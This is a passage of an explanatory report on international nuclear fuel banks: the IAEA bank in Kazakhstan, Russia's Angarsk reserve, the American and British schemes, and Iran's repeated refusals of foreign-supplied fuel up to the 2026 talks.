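The Board considered the plans in June 2009, but some members balked, and the September meeting also made little progress, according to Horner and Meier's *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA*. American diplomats were more hopeful. In a leaked August cable published by Scoop, they reported that non-aligned states, after years of fixed positions on rights, had for the first time raised specific concerns about how a bank would work. In November the US State Department asked its embassies to seek support for the Russian reserve in another cable, *Nuclear Fuel Banks* (2009). The Board normally decides by consensus, but Russia requested a vote.

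| Decision | In favour | Against | Abstained | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian reserve at Angarsk, 27 November 2009 | 23 | Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Venezuela | India, Kenya, Turkey | Azerbaijan |
| IAEA fuel bank, 3 December 2010 | 28 | None | Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia, Venezuela | Pakistan |
| British assurance of enrichment services, 10 March 2011 | 26 | None | Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Tunisia, Venezuela | Pakistan |

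The 2009 vote on the Angarsk reserve suggests that states objected to more than the condition that they forgo enrichment. Eight states voted against the reserve even though it had no such condition and the Board's resolution said that treaty rights "will in no way be affected". A diplomat in Vienna said, in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, that the countries withholding support feared the arrangement could "erode their Article 4 rights". Some had other reasons. Several governments reportedly thought they had too little time to consider the plan, and Brazil already had its own enrichment plant.

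Before the next vote, the 2010 NPT conference unanimously encouraged further discussion of fuel guarantees, as long as they did not affect treaty rights or prejudice national fuel cycle policies. The IAEA fuel bank document was more emphatic about these rights than the Angarsk resolution. It said that member states' rights "shall remain intact", including the right to start or expand their own fuel production, and that no state would have to give them up to receive LEU. An American official told Horner that this tone resulted from discussions with other governments.

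It is hard to tell how much the wording helped, because the Board's membership had also changed. Of the eight countries that had voted no, Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia were no longer members. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela now abstained. Pakistan stayed away, and AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel bank* (2010) reported its absence as a deliberate gesture. India, which had previously abstained, voted in favor and said it would like to take part as a supplier. It could not have been a customer, because the bank requires inspection of all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities.

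Four opponents softened, but none became a supporter. The British plan did slightly worse three months later, although its model agreement reaffirmed Article IV and did not require states to forgo enrichment. Peru and Singapore, which had both voted for the fuel bank, abstained, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011). Trend's *UK's proposed draft resolution, a diplomatic failure* (2011) reported that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the abstentions a diplomatic failure for Britain and said the plan's real purpose was to create hurdles for developing countries.

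### What the sponsors lost

A requirement to give up enrichment would have had customers promise not to enrich uranium in exchange for assured fuel. Dropping the requirement got the guarantees approved, but it also removed what suppliers were supposed to get in return. A state can now qualify for the IAEA fuel bank while building a centrifuge plant, provided that its inspections are in order and the agency has no outstanding concerns.

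The 2005 experts had also expected that customers would have to accept the additional protocol, but Harvey notes that the Angarsk reserve does not require this. He adds that this made little practical difference, because nearly all the eligible countries then building nuclear power stations had already adopted the protocol.

Losing the condition that states give up enrichment probably also mattered less than it seems. A government set on enrichment would never have signed the promise, and many of those willing to sign would never have built a plant. The condition could have influenced countries that had no plans for a plant but might have wanted one in fifteen years. A public promise would have made it more embarrassing to change course and given other governments grounds to object. But those countries were also the most likely to refuse, since one reason customers gave for keeping the right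 to enrich was that they might need it later.

Suppliers that still wanted an explicit promise to give up enrichment had to seek it from each country separately. The United Arab Emirates made that promise to the United States in a 2009 agreement, which offered nuclear cooperation well beyond an emergency supply of fuel.

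## How do the fuel banks work, and what do they promise?

The Board's three votes gave the IAEA two stocks of LEU that it could release and one standard promise about export licences. All three are backups to the ordinary market. The British proposal, which the IAEA circulated in 2011, repeats ElBaradei's scheme of three levels of assurance: the market, back-up commitments from suppliers and their governments, and a physical reserve. The British guarantee belongs to the second level. The bank in Kazakhstan and the Russian reserve at Angarsk belong to the third, which is for a country that has tried everything else.

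### The IAEA bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium (LEU) as uranium hexafluoride, enriched to just under 5%. It fills 60 cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen (Ust-Kamenogorsk in Russian), a city in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the LEU. The plant owns and manages the 880-square-metre high-security warehouse where it is stored, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*.

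Donors paid for the bank, so it takes no money from the IAEA's regular budget. Nuclear Engineering International lists pledges of $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, $49.5 million from the United States, up to €25 million from the European Union, $10 million each from the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, and $5 million from Norway. Kazakhstan contributed later, and the total came to about $150 million. Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* traces the Nuclear Threat Initiative's share to the American investor Warren Buffett. According to Jawerth, the money bought the LEU and should cover running costs until 2036.

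Kazakhstan offered to host the bank in July 2011 and spent four years negotiating the terms with the IAEA. The terms are in the IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement de la République du Kazakhstan* (2017), the French text of the host agreement. Kazakhstan pays for storage, including electricity, heating and staff, and charges the IAEA one euro a year. The IAEA pays for the LEU, its own equipment and transport in both directions.

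Kazakhstan also gave up most of the legal means a host could use to keep the fuel. It accepted that the IAEA's property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, and that Kazakhstan's export prohibitions do not apply to the LEU. Three arbitrators would settle any dispute the two sides could not resolve themselves. The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives at least a year's notice. To prevent the first renewal, either side would have had to give notice by January 2026.

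Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also needed permission to move LEU through neighbouring countries. Russia signed a transit agreement in June 2015 and China signed one in April 2017. The IAEA then held an open tender for the LEU, its largest single purchase ever, and chose two sellers.

The French company Orano supplied the first 32 cylinders. Their journey by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan took more than four weeks (IAEA, 2019). The bank formally opened when they arrived on 17 October 2019. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, completed the stock on 10 December with 28 cylinders, which held 42 tonnes by the IAEA's count. Kazatomprom's uranium came from Kazakhstan, but a Russian plant had enriched it, so nearly half of a reserve meant to protect countries from political interruptions depended on Russian enrichment. This doesn't matter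 much now that the IAEA owns the LEU, but it could matter when the IAEA has to replace it.

The bank was still in working order in the autumn of 2025. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) describes a visit that September by three IAEA staff members and three outside experts, who reviewed the bank's safety and physical protection. The IAEA must have the cylinders recertified from time to time, because LEU could not leave the site in a cylinder that no longer met international transport standards.

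### A withdrawal, step by step

Suppose a country has one 1,000-megawatt reactor and buys its LEU abroad. It quarrels with its usual supplier's government, which then stops the exports.

The IAEA will release LEU to a country only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant and the country cannot get LEU from the market, from another government or by any other means. The disruption can affect either the availability of LEU or its transfer, so a blocked transport route could presumably count as well as a refusal to sell. A country does not qualify if another seller is willing to deliver, even at a higher price.

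If the search fails, the country applies to the Director General, who checks its safeguards record against three criteria:

- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA will inspect the LEU it receives.
- In its most recent report on safeguards, the IAEA concluded that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The Board of Governors is not considering any issue about safeguards in that country.

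An earlier draft required only a safeguards agreement covering the LEU itself, which would have opened the bank to nuclear-weapon states and to countries outside the NPT (Carnegie Endowment, 2009).

The Director General decides whether the country qualifies and keeps the Board informed, but the Board does not vote on the request. The same rule applies at Angarsk. Khlopkov's study in Yudin explains that the Board may include the government that stopped the exports, which might try to block the replacement fuel too.

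The rule still leaves some room for politics. A country loses its eligibility if the Board is considering a safeguards issue there, and the Board's members decide what it considers. Harvey responds that a majority of the 35 members could reject a false accusation. That should protect a country from one hostile supplier, but it would be less help to a country on bad terms with most of the Board, whether or not the accusation was fair.

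Once the Director General has approved the request, the country signs a supply agreement with the IAEA, promising to use the LEU only to make fuel for a power reactor and never for any military purpose. The country may not enrich the LEU further, reprocess it or pass it to another country unless the IAEA agrees. Safeguards and standards for safety and physical protection apply throughout.

Before the plant prepares the cylinders for shipment, the country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank. The bank offers access to LEU, but no discount or credit. If the crisis that cut off the country's supply has also raised world prices, the country pays the higher price.

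The IAEA must then give Kazakhstan at least 90 days' notice of what it plans to export and at least 30 days' notice of the transport details. A train takes the cylinders out of Kazakhstan, most likely across Russia or China, to a plant that can turn the LEU into fuel. If the trip takes as long as the French delivery did, the LEU reaches that plant about four months after the IAEA first gives notice. The plant then needs more time to make the fuel before the operator can load it. Meanwhile, the IAEA spends the country's payment on replacement LEU.

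This is slow, but a reactor usually runs for 12 to 18 months between refuelling stops, so a government that applied soon after a cutoff would probably get its fuel in time. However, the criteria encourage it to approach other sellers first. It could spend most of a year doing that, and the fuel might then arrive too late.

### The Russian reserve at Angarsk

The reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, is a third larger than the IAEA bank and nine years older. It contains 120 tonnes of LEU, also as uranium hexafluoride, enriched to between 2% and 4.95%, with at least a third at 4.95%. Russia finished stocking it in November 2010, and the agreement with the IAEA took effect early the next year.

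Russia owns the LEU and pays all the costs of keeping it, which are small compared with its value. Preparing the storage building cost about $1 million, and Khlopkov puts the yearly upkeep in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The IAEA valued the LEU at about $250 million when the agreement was signed in March 2010, and the IAEA's *Russia Inaugurates World's First Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* put it at more than $300 million that December.

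A withdrawal also begins with a request to the Director General. The country must show that the disruption is unrelated to technical or commercial problems. The standard of proof is fairly generous. According to Khlopkov, the IAEA would consider a claim if the initial evidence supported it and no clear information contradicted it. The safeguards checks are much the same as for the IAEA bank. The country then signs a supply agreement with similar limits on what it may do with the LEU.

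The Director General notifies Russia, which has promised to issue the transport and export licences without delay. Russia moves the LEU from Angarsk to the port of St Petersburg at its own expense. There, ownership passes to the IAEA and then almost immediately to the customer. The IAEA insisted on a handover at the port because it did not want to be liable for a nuclear accident during the journey across Russia.

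The price is the average spot price for the month before the request. The whole reserve was valued at $300 million in early 2011, and at that valuation one yearly reload for a large reactor would have cost about $50 million. The proceeds go towards refilling the reserve, although the agreement commits Russia and the IAEA only to discuss how.

The IAEA lists the Angarsk reserve among the existing guarantees in the overview of its own fuel bank. But a government that has been trying since 2022 to end its dependence on Russian fuel is unlikely to want its emergency supply stored in Russia.

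### The enrichment centre on the same site

People often confuse the reserve with the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, which is on the same site. The reserve is an emergency stock that the IAEA can draw on. The centre is a Russian company in which other countries' state-owned companies buy shares, and the IAEA has no regular role in running it.

Kazakhstan joined as a founder in 2007, paying 2.6 million roubles (about $100,000) for 10% of the shares. Ukraine later took 10%, and Armenia arranged to do the same, which would leave Russia with 70%. Russia was willing to sell more shares but meant to keep a majority. Shareholders can buy enrichment at market prices, receive dividends and have a say in the company's business.

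In the founding agreement, reprinted in Yudin, Russia agrees not to transfer enrichment technology, equipment or designs to the centre or its members. The centre has no centrifuges of its own. It relies on the neighbouring Angarsk Electrolysis Chemical Complex, which set aside 600,000 SWU a year for it, and specialists from the member countries have no access to its centrifuges. Khlopkov considers the lack of its own enrichment capacity the centre's most serious shortcoming.

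The guaranteed amounts are small too. The 600,000 SWU would refuel five or six large reactors each year, so a 10% share covers about half of one reactor's needs. Ukraine had 15 reactors when it joined. Members could ask for more if others, mainly Russia, did not use their full quotas. By February 2011 the centre had completed only one delivery, a trial shipment in December 2008 to a customer it did not name.

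The centre offers countries some income but does not teach them how to enrich uranium, because Russia designed it to provide enrichment without spreading the technology. The security it offers depends even more on good relations with Russia than the reserve's does. Ukraine held shares in the centre but still gave up Russian fuel altogether in 2022.

### The American and British schemes

The United States has its own stock, the American Assured Fuel Supply, which Exchange Monitor dates to 2011. It grew out of the American reserve proposed in 2005. The IAEA does not control it. It might reassure a customer worried about Russia, but it does little for one worried about changes in American policy.

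The British guarantee, called the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, adds a government promise to an ordinary contract and keeps no stock. The supplier's government, the customer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside the contract, and the Director General confirms that the customer belongs to the NPT and meets the usual safeguards criteria. The supplier's government then issues an export licence and promises not to revoke it, with exceptions for its international obligations and published licensing standards.

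The model agreement automatically suspends the licence if the Director General can no longer confirm that the customer qualifies. The supplier's government may then ask the customer to return the LEU, along with any nuclear material produced from it. The agreement lasts up to three years, which is short compared with the life of a reactor.

Harvey points out that no court could punish a supplier for breaking the promise. He thinks the IAEA's involvement would still have some effect, because a government that stopped exports to a customer the IAEA had just approved would find it hard to deny a political motive. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the supplier's fear of embarrassment, so it is weaker if the supplier is openly hostile to the customer.

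| Scheme | Owner | Location | Size | Trigger | Who decides | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank | IAEA | Oskemen, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes of LEU | Exceptional disruption and no other source | IAEA Director General | Full cost of restocking |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia, until delivery | Angarsk, Russia | 120 tonnes of LEU | Disruption with no technical or commercial cause | IAEA Director General; Russia then delivers | Average spot price in the month before the request |
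| American Assured Fuel Supply | US government | United States | LEU from 17.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium | Supply disruption | US government | Set by the US government |
| British guarantee | No stock | No fixed site | No stock | Applies throughout a supply contract | Supplier's government, once the Director General confirms eligibility | Contract price |

### How long would the fuel last?

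A new reactor needs a full core of fuel to start up. After that, the operator typically replaces about a third of the fuel each year. Published estimates for a 1,000-megawatt reactor use this pattern but differ on how much fuel is needed.

Jawerth equates the IAEA bank's 90 tonnes with one full core or three reloads, which works out to 30 tonnes a reload. World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* (2010) equates Angarsk's 120 tonnes with two cores or six reloads, which works out to 20 tonnes a reload. The estimates may differ because they assume different reactors and fuel, or because one counts only the uranium and the other counts the whole weight of the uranium hexafluoride, about a third of which is fluorine.

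On the published figures, a country starting up a new reactor could use the entire IAEA bank on the first core and have nothing left for the first reload. The same reactor would take half of the Angarsk reserve and leave enough for three reloads. The stocks go further with reactors that are already running:

| Running reactors of 1,000 megawatts | IAEA bank alone | Angarsk reserve alone | Both together |
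|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 6 | 6 months | 1 year | 18 months |
| 15 | About 10 weeks | About 5 months | About 7 months |

For a country with one or two reactors, this is a substantial amount of fuel. Three years would be long enough to find a new supplier, and perhaps for the original dispute to end or a new government to take office. Many of the countries the sponsors had in mind were new to nuclear power and would have had only one or two reactors.

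In a country with a large fleet, the IAEA bank would delay a fuel shortage only briefly. If the country had 15 reactors that each refuelled once a year, the bank could supply three of them, once. The utilities' own stocks would probably matter more. The banks would also run out quickly if one dispute cut off several countries together, and the eligibility criteria set no order of priority among them. Refilling would be hardest then, because the IAEA would be looking for LEU in the same disrupted market as everyone else.

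### What the promise leaves out

Both banks promise only LEU, which must still be made into fuel assemblies. If a country has a Russian reactor and a dispute with Russia, its usual fabricator belongs to the same government that cut off its LEU. Unless the country's regulator had already approved another company's assemblies, the country could have a valid claim to the bank's LEU but no fabricator to send it to.

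This is probably the largest gap in the guarantees, and their designers knew about it. The British proposal mentions that governments could later extend the same kind of promise to companies that fabricate fuel. Harvey suggests going back to Japan's 2006 plan, which covered every step up to finished fuel. He adds that guarantees for steps other than enrichment might also ease the suspicion that the guarantees were meant to restrict countries' right to enrich. Both ideas are sensible, but neither is part of the guarantees the Board approved.

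Delivery is the other difficulty. How much it matters depends on who the country has quarrelled with.

Angarsk looks fairly dependable for a customer in a dispute with the United States or European governments, since Russia could honour its commitment without political damage and might welcome the chance. A customer in a dispute with Russia would have to trust the Russian government to license the export and carry the LEU to St Petersburg, because the Director General can order a release but cannot collect the LEU without Russia's cooperation.

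The bank in Kazakhstan is much better protected against this problem, because the IAEA owns the LEU and the host has agreed not to interfere. The protection is not complete, though. Both of the 2019 deliveries came from or through Russia. The IAEA also has a transit agreement with China, but it has less experience with that route because it did not use it to stock the bank. A country in dispute with Russia would probably still get its LEU through China, but one in dispute with both would depend on them keeping their transit promises to the IAEA.

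The two banks are more convincing together than either is alone, because a customer can reasonably expect at least one of them to be beyond the control of the government it fears. That is an improvement on the 1970s, when a country refused by the United States had few other suppliers.

### Has anyone used the banks?

No country is publicly known to have drawn on either bank by late 2026. The Ulba plant has reported that nobody had requested fuel from the IAEA bank since its stock was completed in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

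The nuclear industry expected this. When Russia finished stocking the Angarsk reserve in 2010, Steve Kidd of the World Nuclear Association told World Nuclear News that it would very probably never be used, because it was so unlikely that every possible seller would refuse a country. He thought the reserve might still comfort governments that felt vulnerable. Thomas Countryman, a US assistant secretary of state, similarly said in 2015 that the bank in Kazakhstan was "not the first place you go to", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*.

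A fuel bank can go unused without having failed, because customers can turn to it only if they can't buy fuel on the market. They have nearly always found another seller. Even after 2022, the utilities that left Russian suppliers could sign contracts elsewhere, so they had no grounds to request fuel from a bank.

But the record could also be empty because the criteria shut out the countries most likely to need help. A government that several suppliers refuse at once is often in a dispute with them over its nuclear activities. The criteria would have excluded India at the time of the Tarapur dispute, and Iran while the Board was considering its safeguards record. Other sellers are willing to supply most of the countries that can qualify.

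Because no country has drawn on the banks, their promise is also untested where it is weakest. The IAEA has brought LEU into Kazakhstan, but it has never had to ship any out to a customer over a powerful government's objections. Nobody knows how quickly the Director General would decide, or whether Russia would send LEU to a country it was trying to punish.

The withdrawal record also cannot show whether the banks have limited the spread of enrichment, which was the main reason for building them. A government that dropped its plans for an enrichment plant because it trusted the banks would keep buying fuel on the market and would never need to request any from a bank.

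## Why did Iran insist on enriching its own uranium?

Between 2005 and 2026, other governments offered Iran enriched uranium from abroad four times. Three of the offers would have ended Iranian control of enrichment at home, and Iran rejected all three. The other offer was a swap to fuel a research reactor, which failed even though it would have let Iran continue enriching.

Iranian leaders say foreign suppliers have failed them too often to be trusted. Steve Witkoff, the US envoy behind the most recent offer, concluded that a government refusing free fuel must want a bomb. Iran had been trying to buy nuclear fuel and reactors abroad for thirty years by the time of the first offer, and that experience only partly supports its leaders' complaint.

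### Thirty years as a customer

In the 1970s Iran bought into a foreign enrichment plant, as advocates of fuel guarantees would later recommend. The Shah's government signed a nuclear agreement with France in 1974 and became a part-owner of Eurodif, the French-led enrichment company. According to a report from the period, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, a French-Iranian company called Sofidif held 25% of Eurodif and Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which gave Iran an indirect stake of 10%. Iran also took 20% of a sister company that was to study whether to build a second plant.

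According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, Iran lent money for the Eurodif plant, was entitled to 10% of the plant's output and paid $180 million in advance. It never received any fuel. The government that took power in the 1979 revolution had itself cancelled the contract, and a settlement in 1991 returned $1.6 billion to Iran. Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that the 1991 terms gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium.

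Iranians often say that Iran paid and got nothing. Goldemberg also counts 1979 as a supply interruption, although Iran itself caused it. Still, the later arrangement reflects poorly on shared ownership, since Iran owned a tenth of an enrichment plant and could not buy fuel from it. The resentment also extended well beyond one government. *Can Iran Trust Russia and France With Its Uranium?* (2009), an opinion piece on the website Antiwar.com, argues that distrust of France had nothing to do with Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, whom many Iranians considered illegitimate.

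Iran had a stronger grievance over the Tehran Research Reactor, a small reactor that makes medical isotopes and has run since 1967. The United States supplied the reactor, which first ran on weapons-grade uranium, but American fuel deliveries ended with the revolution. Argentina later converted it to run on uranium enriched to 20% and supplied the fuel. Kelsey Davenport, who directs non-proliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, estimates in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (2026) that the reactor uses only 5 to 7 kg a year. Her account of the 2026 talks is the main alternative to Witkoff's.

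A West German company began building Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr on the Gulf coast, in 1975. The company left after the revolution, and Iraqi aircraft bombed the site during the Iran-Iraq War. In 1995 Russia agreed to finish one reactor of about 1,000 megawatts. Under a 2005 contract, Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back after use. The first fuel arrived in December 2007, after a dispute over payments, and the reactor began supplying electricity in 2011, roughly a decade late.

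Some Iranians suspected that Russia was deliberately delaying Bushehr to please the United States. They may have been right, but Russia did deliver, and it kept fuelling the reactor through years of sanctions. Of Iran's three experiences as a customer, Bushehr best supports relying on a foreign supplier, but even there the supplier had many opportunities to apply pressure.

### Russia's joint venture

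In late 2005 Russia proposed a compromise between Iran and the Western governments that wanted it to stop enriching uranium. Iran would give up enrichment but keep some other steps of the fuel cycle at home, and a jointly owned company would enrich uranium for it in Russia. The Arms Control Association noted that the plan resembled Eurodif, which it called a troubled model.

Iran sent mixed signals for several months. Its negotiators were willing to discuss a venture in Russia in addition to enrichment at home, but Russia was offering the venture as a replacement. Iran restarted enrichment work at its Natanz plant in February 2006, the IAEA's Board sent the dispute to the UN Security Council, and the proposal lapsed.

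The venture seems to have offered Iran nothing that Eurodif had not. Iran would again have owned part of a foreign plant without learning how it worked, and the host could again have withheld the product. Russia later dropped a similar condition from its Angarsk centre when Australia, Canada and others objected. Unlike Iran, those countries had not hidden a centrifuge program from inspectors, so treating them differently was reasonable, but it did nothing to soften Iran's complaint about discrimination.

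### A swap for the research reactor

By 2009 the Tehran reactor was running low on Argentine fuel. At talks in Geneva on 1 October, Iran agreed to send low-enriched uranium from Natanz abroad, where Russia would enrich it further and France would make it into reactor fuel. Acton (2009) warned the same day that technical problems could derail the plan.

The swap attracted Western governments because it would have left Iran with less LEU than it needed for a bomb. But Iran would have had to give up most of its stock and wait for France, its partner in Eurodif, to send back fuel. Iran asked to exchange the LEU for the fuel at the same time, on its own territory. The other parties refused because the swap benefited them only if the LEU left Iran early, and the talks stalled. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20% itself.

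In May, with new UN sanctions close, Iran agreed with Turkey and Brazil to send out 1,200 kg of LEU in return for 120 kg of reactor fuel. By then, 1,200 kg was too small a share of Iran's stock. FAS's *Iran Fuel Negotiations* put the stock at about 3,100 kg later that year, so the swap would have left well over half of it in Iran. The article adds that Iran could have replaced what it gave up, because the deal didn't require it to stop enriching. The sanctions went ahead and the swap never took place.

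Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader until 2026, remembered this as an American betrayal. FAS describes the May agreement as a last-minute attempt to avoid sanctions. Both accounts could easily be true. The episode showed that the two sides could not complete even a small exchange when one of them had to deliver first. It did not test whether Iran would give up enrichment in exchange for fuel, because nobody asked it to. The failed exchange also left Iran enriching uranium to 20% at home, and uranium at that level takes much less further work to turn into weapons material than power-reactor fuel does.

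### The 2015 deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers, instead let Iran enrich uranium but limited the amount and capped the level at 3.67%, which is suitable for power-reactor fuel. Iran also cut the number of its working centrifuges, sent most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia and accepted close inspection. Experts estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to Ynet's *Uranium enrichment allowed under nuclear deal US has offered to Iran*.

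The deal gave Iran relief from sanctions in exchange for the limits. It did not depend on a promise to supply fuel, so Iran's opinion of foreign suppliers mattered less. Critics disliked the expiry dates. Most of the restrictions would have lapsed between eight and 25 years after signing (Axios, *Witkoff says any Iran nuclear deal should last indefinitely*, 2026), and Iran could then have legally built a much larger program.

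Iran was complying with the nuclear deal when President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, and it stayed within the limits for about another year. In July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had exceeded the limits on both its stockpile and its enrichment level. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Iranian nuclear issue* says the American withdrawal did not justify this. By 2025 Iran was enriching to 60% and, according to Ynet, needed days to produce enough material for a bomb. It had also removed monitoring equipment, so inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges it had or where it was making them.

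This is the only arrangement described here that both sides carried out, and it lasted about three years. No one can know whether Iran would have kept to it once the limits expired.

### The regional consortium

In May 2025, after five rounds of talks, Oman relayed to Iran an American proposal that tried to combine limited enrichment with outside supply. The United States would help Iran build power reactors and would begin negotiating a consortium of Arab states to run enrichment plants. Iran could keep enriching at low levels for several years, but would have to stop all its own enrichment once the consortium was operating.

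Iran was open to a consortium so long as the plant was in Iran, possibly on the Gulf islands of Kish or Qeshm, according to officials quoted by Iran International (2025), a Persian-language news channel based in London. The United States wanted it elsewhere. A country can host a plant without learning the technology. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes "black-box" plants, which foreigners run while keeping the designs secret from the host, as Urenco does in the United States. But Iran already built its own centrifuges, so keeping designs secret would have achieved less there than in a country new to enrichment. The dispute over location was more about control, because Iran could seize a plant on its own soil but could be shut out of one in a neighbouring country.

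Khamenei rejected the proposal in a speech on 4 June. He said that the Americans had broken their promise of 20% fuel, and that depending on them went against a national belief in self-reliance. He also called the nuclear industry a "parent industry" with uses well beyond energy, and said Americans had no standing to decide whether Iran could enrich at all. A more reliable fuel supply would have answered only the first objection and perhaps part of the second.

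American policy was also unclear. Trump wrote that week that he would not allow any enrichment, which contradicted the reported draft. Iran's foreign ministry complained that the offer contained no credible assurance that sanctions would end. Nine days after Khamenei's speech, while negotiations were still officially under way, Israel attacked Iran. The United States joined in by bombing the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

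### Free fuel for no enrichment

Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, held three more rounds of talks with Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in February 2026. In the last round, in Geneva on 26 February, the Americans offered Iran free nuclear fuel if it gave up enrichment. US officials described the offer to reporters as a test of whether Iran's purposes were peaceful, according to The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026).

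American accounts differ on how long Iran would have had to stop enriching uranium. Witkoff spoke of "10 years of no enrichment whatsoever" in Fox News' *There's 'almost no stopping' Iran from enriching uranium*. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* that officials who briefed reporters on 28 February called the offer "free nuclear fuel forever". The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said on 4 March that Iran would have had to dismantle its enrichment facilities permanently. She added that the package included an end to sanctions and a joint civil nuclear program with American investment (Iran International, *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes*, 2026).

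The permanent version seems more likely to have been the formal position. On the day of the meeting, before anyone had a war to justify, Faucon, Ward and Holliday (2026) reported in *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* that the Americans insisted on terms with no expiry. Witkoff had said much the same two days earlier. Ten years may have been a fallback he raised at the meeting.

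A permanent ban is the strictest form of the old condition that countries forgo enrichment, and many countries with no interest in weapons had refused a milder version. A ten-year halt with free fuel was much closer to what Iran itself was proposing, so rejecting it outright would be harder to explain than rejecting a permanent ban.

Witkoff said the Iranians called free fuel "an assault on our dignity". No one on the Iranian side has published a record of the exchange. Another American official complained that the Iranians "twisted themselves into pretzels" to present enrichment as a national right and a matter of pride.

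Iran brought its own proposal, about half a dozen pages long, but did not let the Americans keep it. Officials familiar with it told the Arms Control Association that Iran would pause enrichment for several years, then resume on a scale matched to research reactors it planned to build over a decade. It wanted to enrich to 20%, using up to 30 linked groups of one type of advanced centrifuge. It would accept broad inspection and would not accumulate enriched uranium as gas. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its 60% uranium. Faucon and colleagues mention other options, including cutting the enrichment level to 1.5%.

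American officials objected that enrichment to 20% was more than five times the 2015 cap, and that Iran was asking to make over seven times the uranium it needed for medical purposes. Witkoff also distrusted the Tehran reactor, because Iran had seven or eight years' worth of fuel for it. Davenport replies that the IAEA had published the figure, 45.5 kg in finished fuel assemblies, and that earlier trouble getting fuel may explain why Iran kept so much. To use the fuel in a weapon, Iran would first have had to turn it back into gas, and Israel had destroyed Iran's conversion plant the previous June. But the surplus also weakens Iran's case, because a government with seven years of fuel in stock did not urgently need to make more.

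Davenport points out that the 20% enrichment level is only one factor in how quickly a country could make a bomb's worth of uranium. The speed also depends on the number and quality of its centrifuges and on how much enriched gas it has ready to feed into them. If Iran really turned each batch straight into fuel, it would have little gas to feed into the centrifuges. She still thought the plan too loose to prevent weapons work, and the two sides had not discussed how inspectors would check it, but as an opening offer it gave them something to negotiate over.

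Oman, which was mediating, reported substantial progress and said technical talks would follow on 2 March. Kushner told Trump that an improved version of the 2015 deal was probably available but would take months. On 28 February, before the technical talks could begin, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing Khamenei.

### From free fuel to a suspension

After Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April, the two sides bargained over how long Iran would suspend enrichment. In late April the United States wanted Iran to stop for at least a decade and send its enriched uranium abroad, according to Axios' *Iran offers U.S. deal to reopen strait but postpone nuclear talks*. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (2026) reports that Trump was willing to settle for a 20-year suspension. By mid-June he was suggesting 15 years, according to Davenport's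 *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Iran would consider a suspension but wanted a shorter one.

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June. According to the transcript in Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides had yet to agree on what to do with its enriched uranium, but would at a minimum dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. They agreed only to "discuss the issue of enrichment" and Iran's "nuclear needs" in a final deal, due within 60 days. The memorandum provides for a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion but does not mention a fuel supply.

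The free fuel offered in February had therefore dropped out of the written agreement within four months, and nobody seems to have objected. But the day after the signing, Vice President JD Vance still said that the final deal would bar enrichment, according to Iran International's *US says Iran deal will end enrichment, destroy uranium stocks, cap missiles* (2026).

Fighting over attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz resumed about two weeks after the ceasefire was announced, and the 17 August deadline passed without a deal. In late September, a Middle Eastern official involved in the talks said that Iran had been close to compromising on its nuclear program earlier in the year (The Jerusalem Post, *Mediators pressing Iran for nuclear program concessions for US peace talks*).

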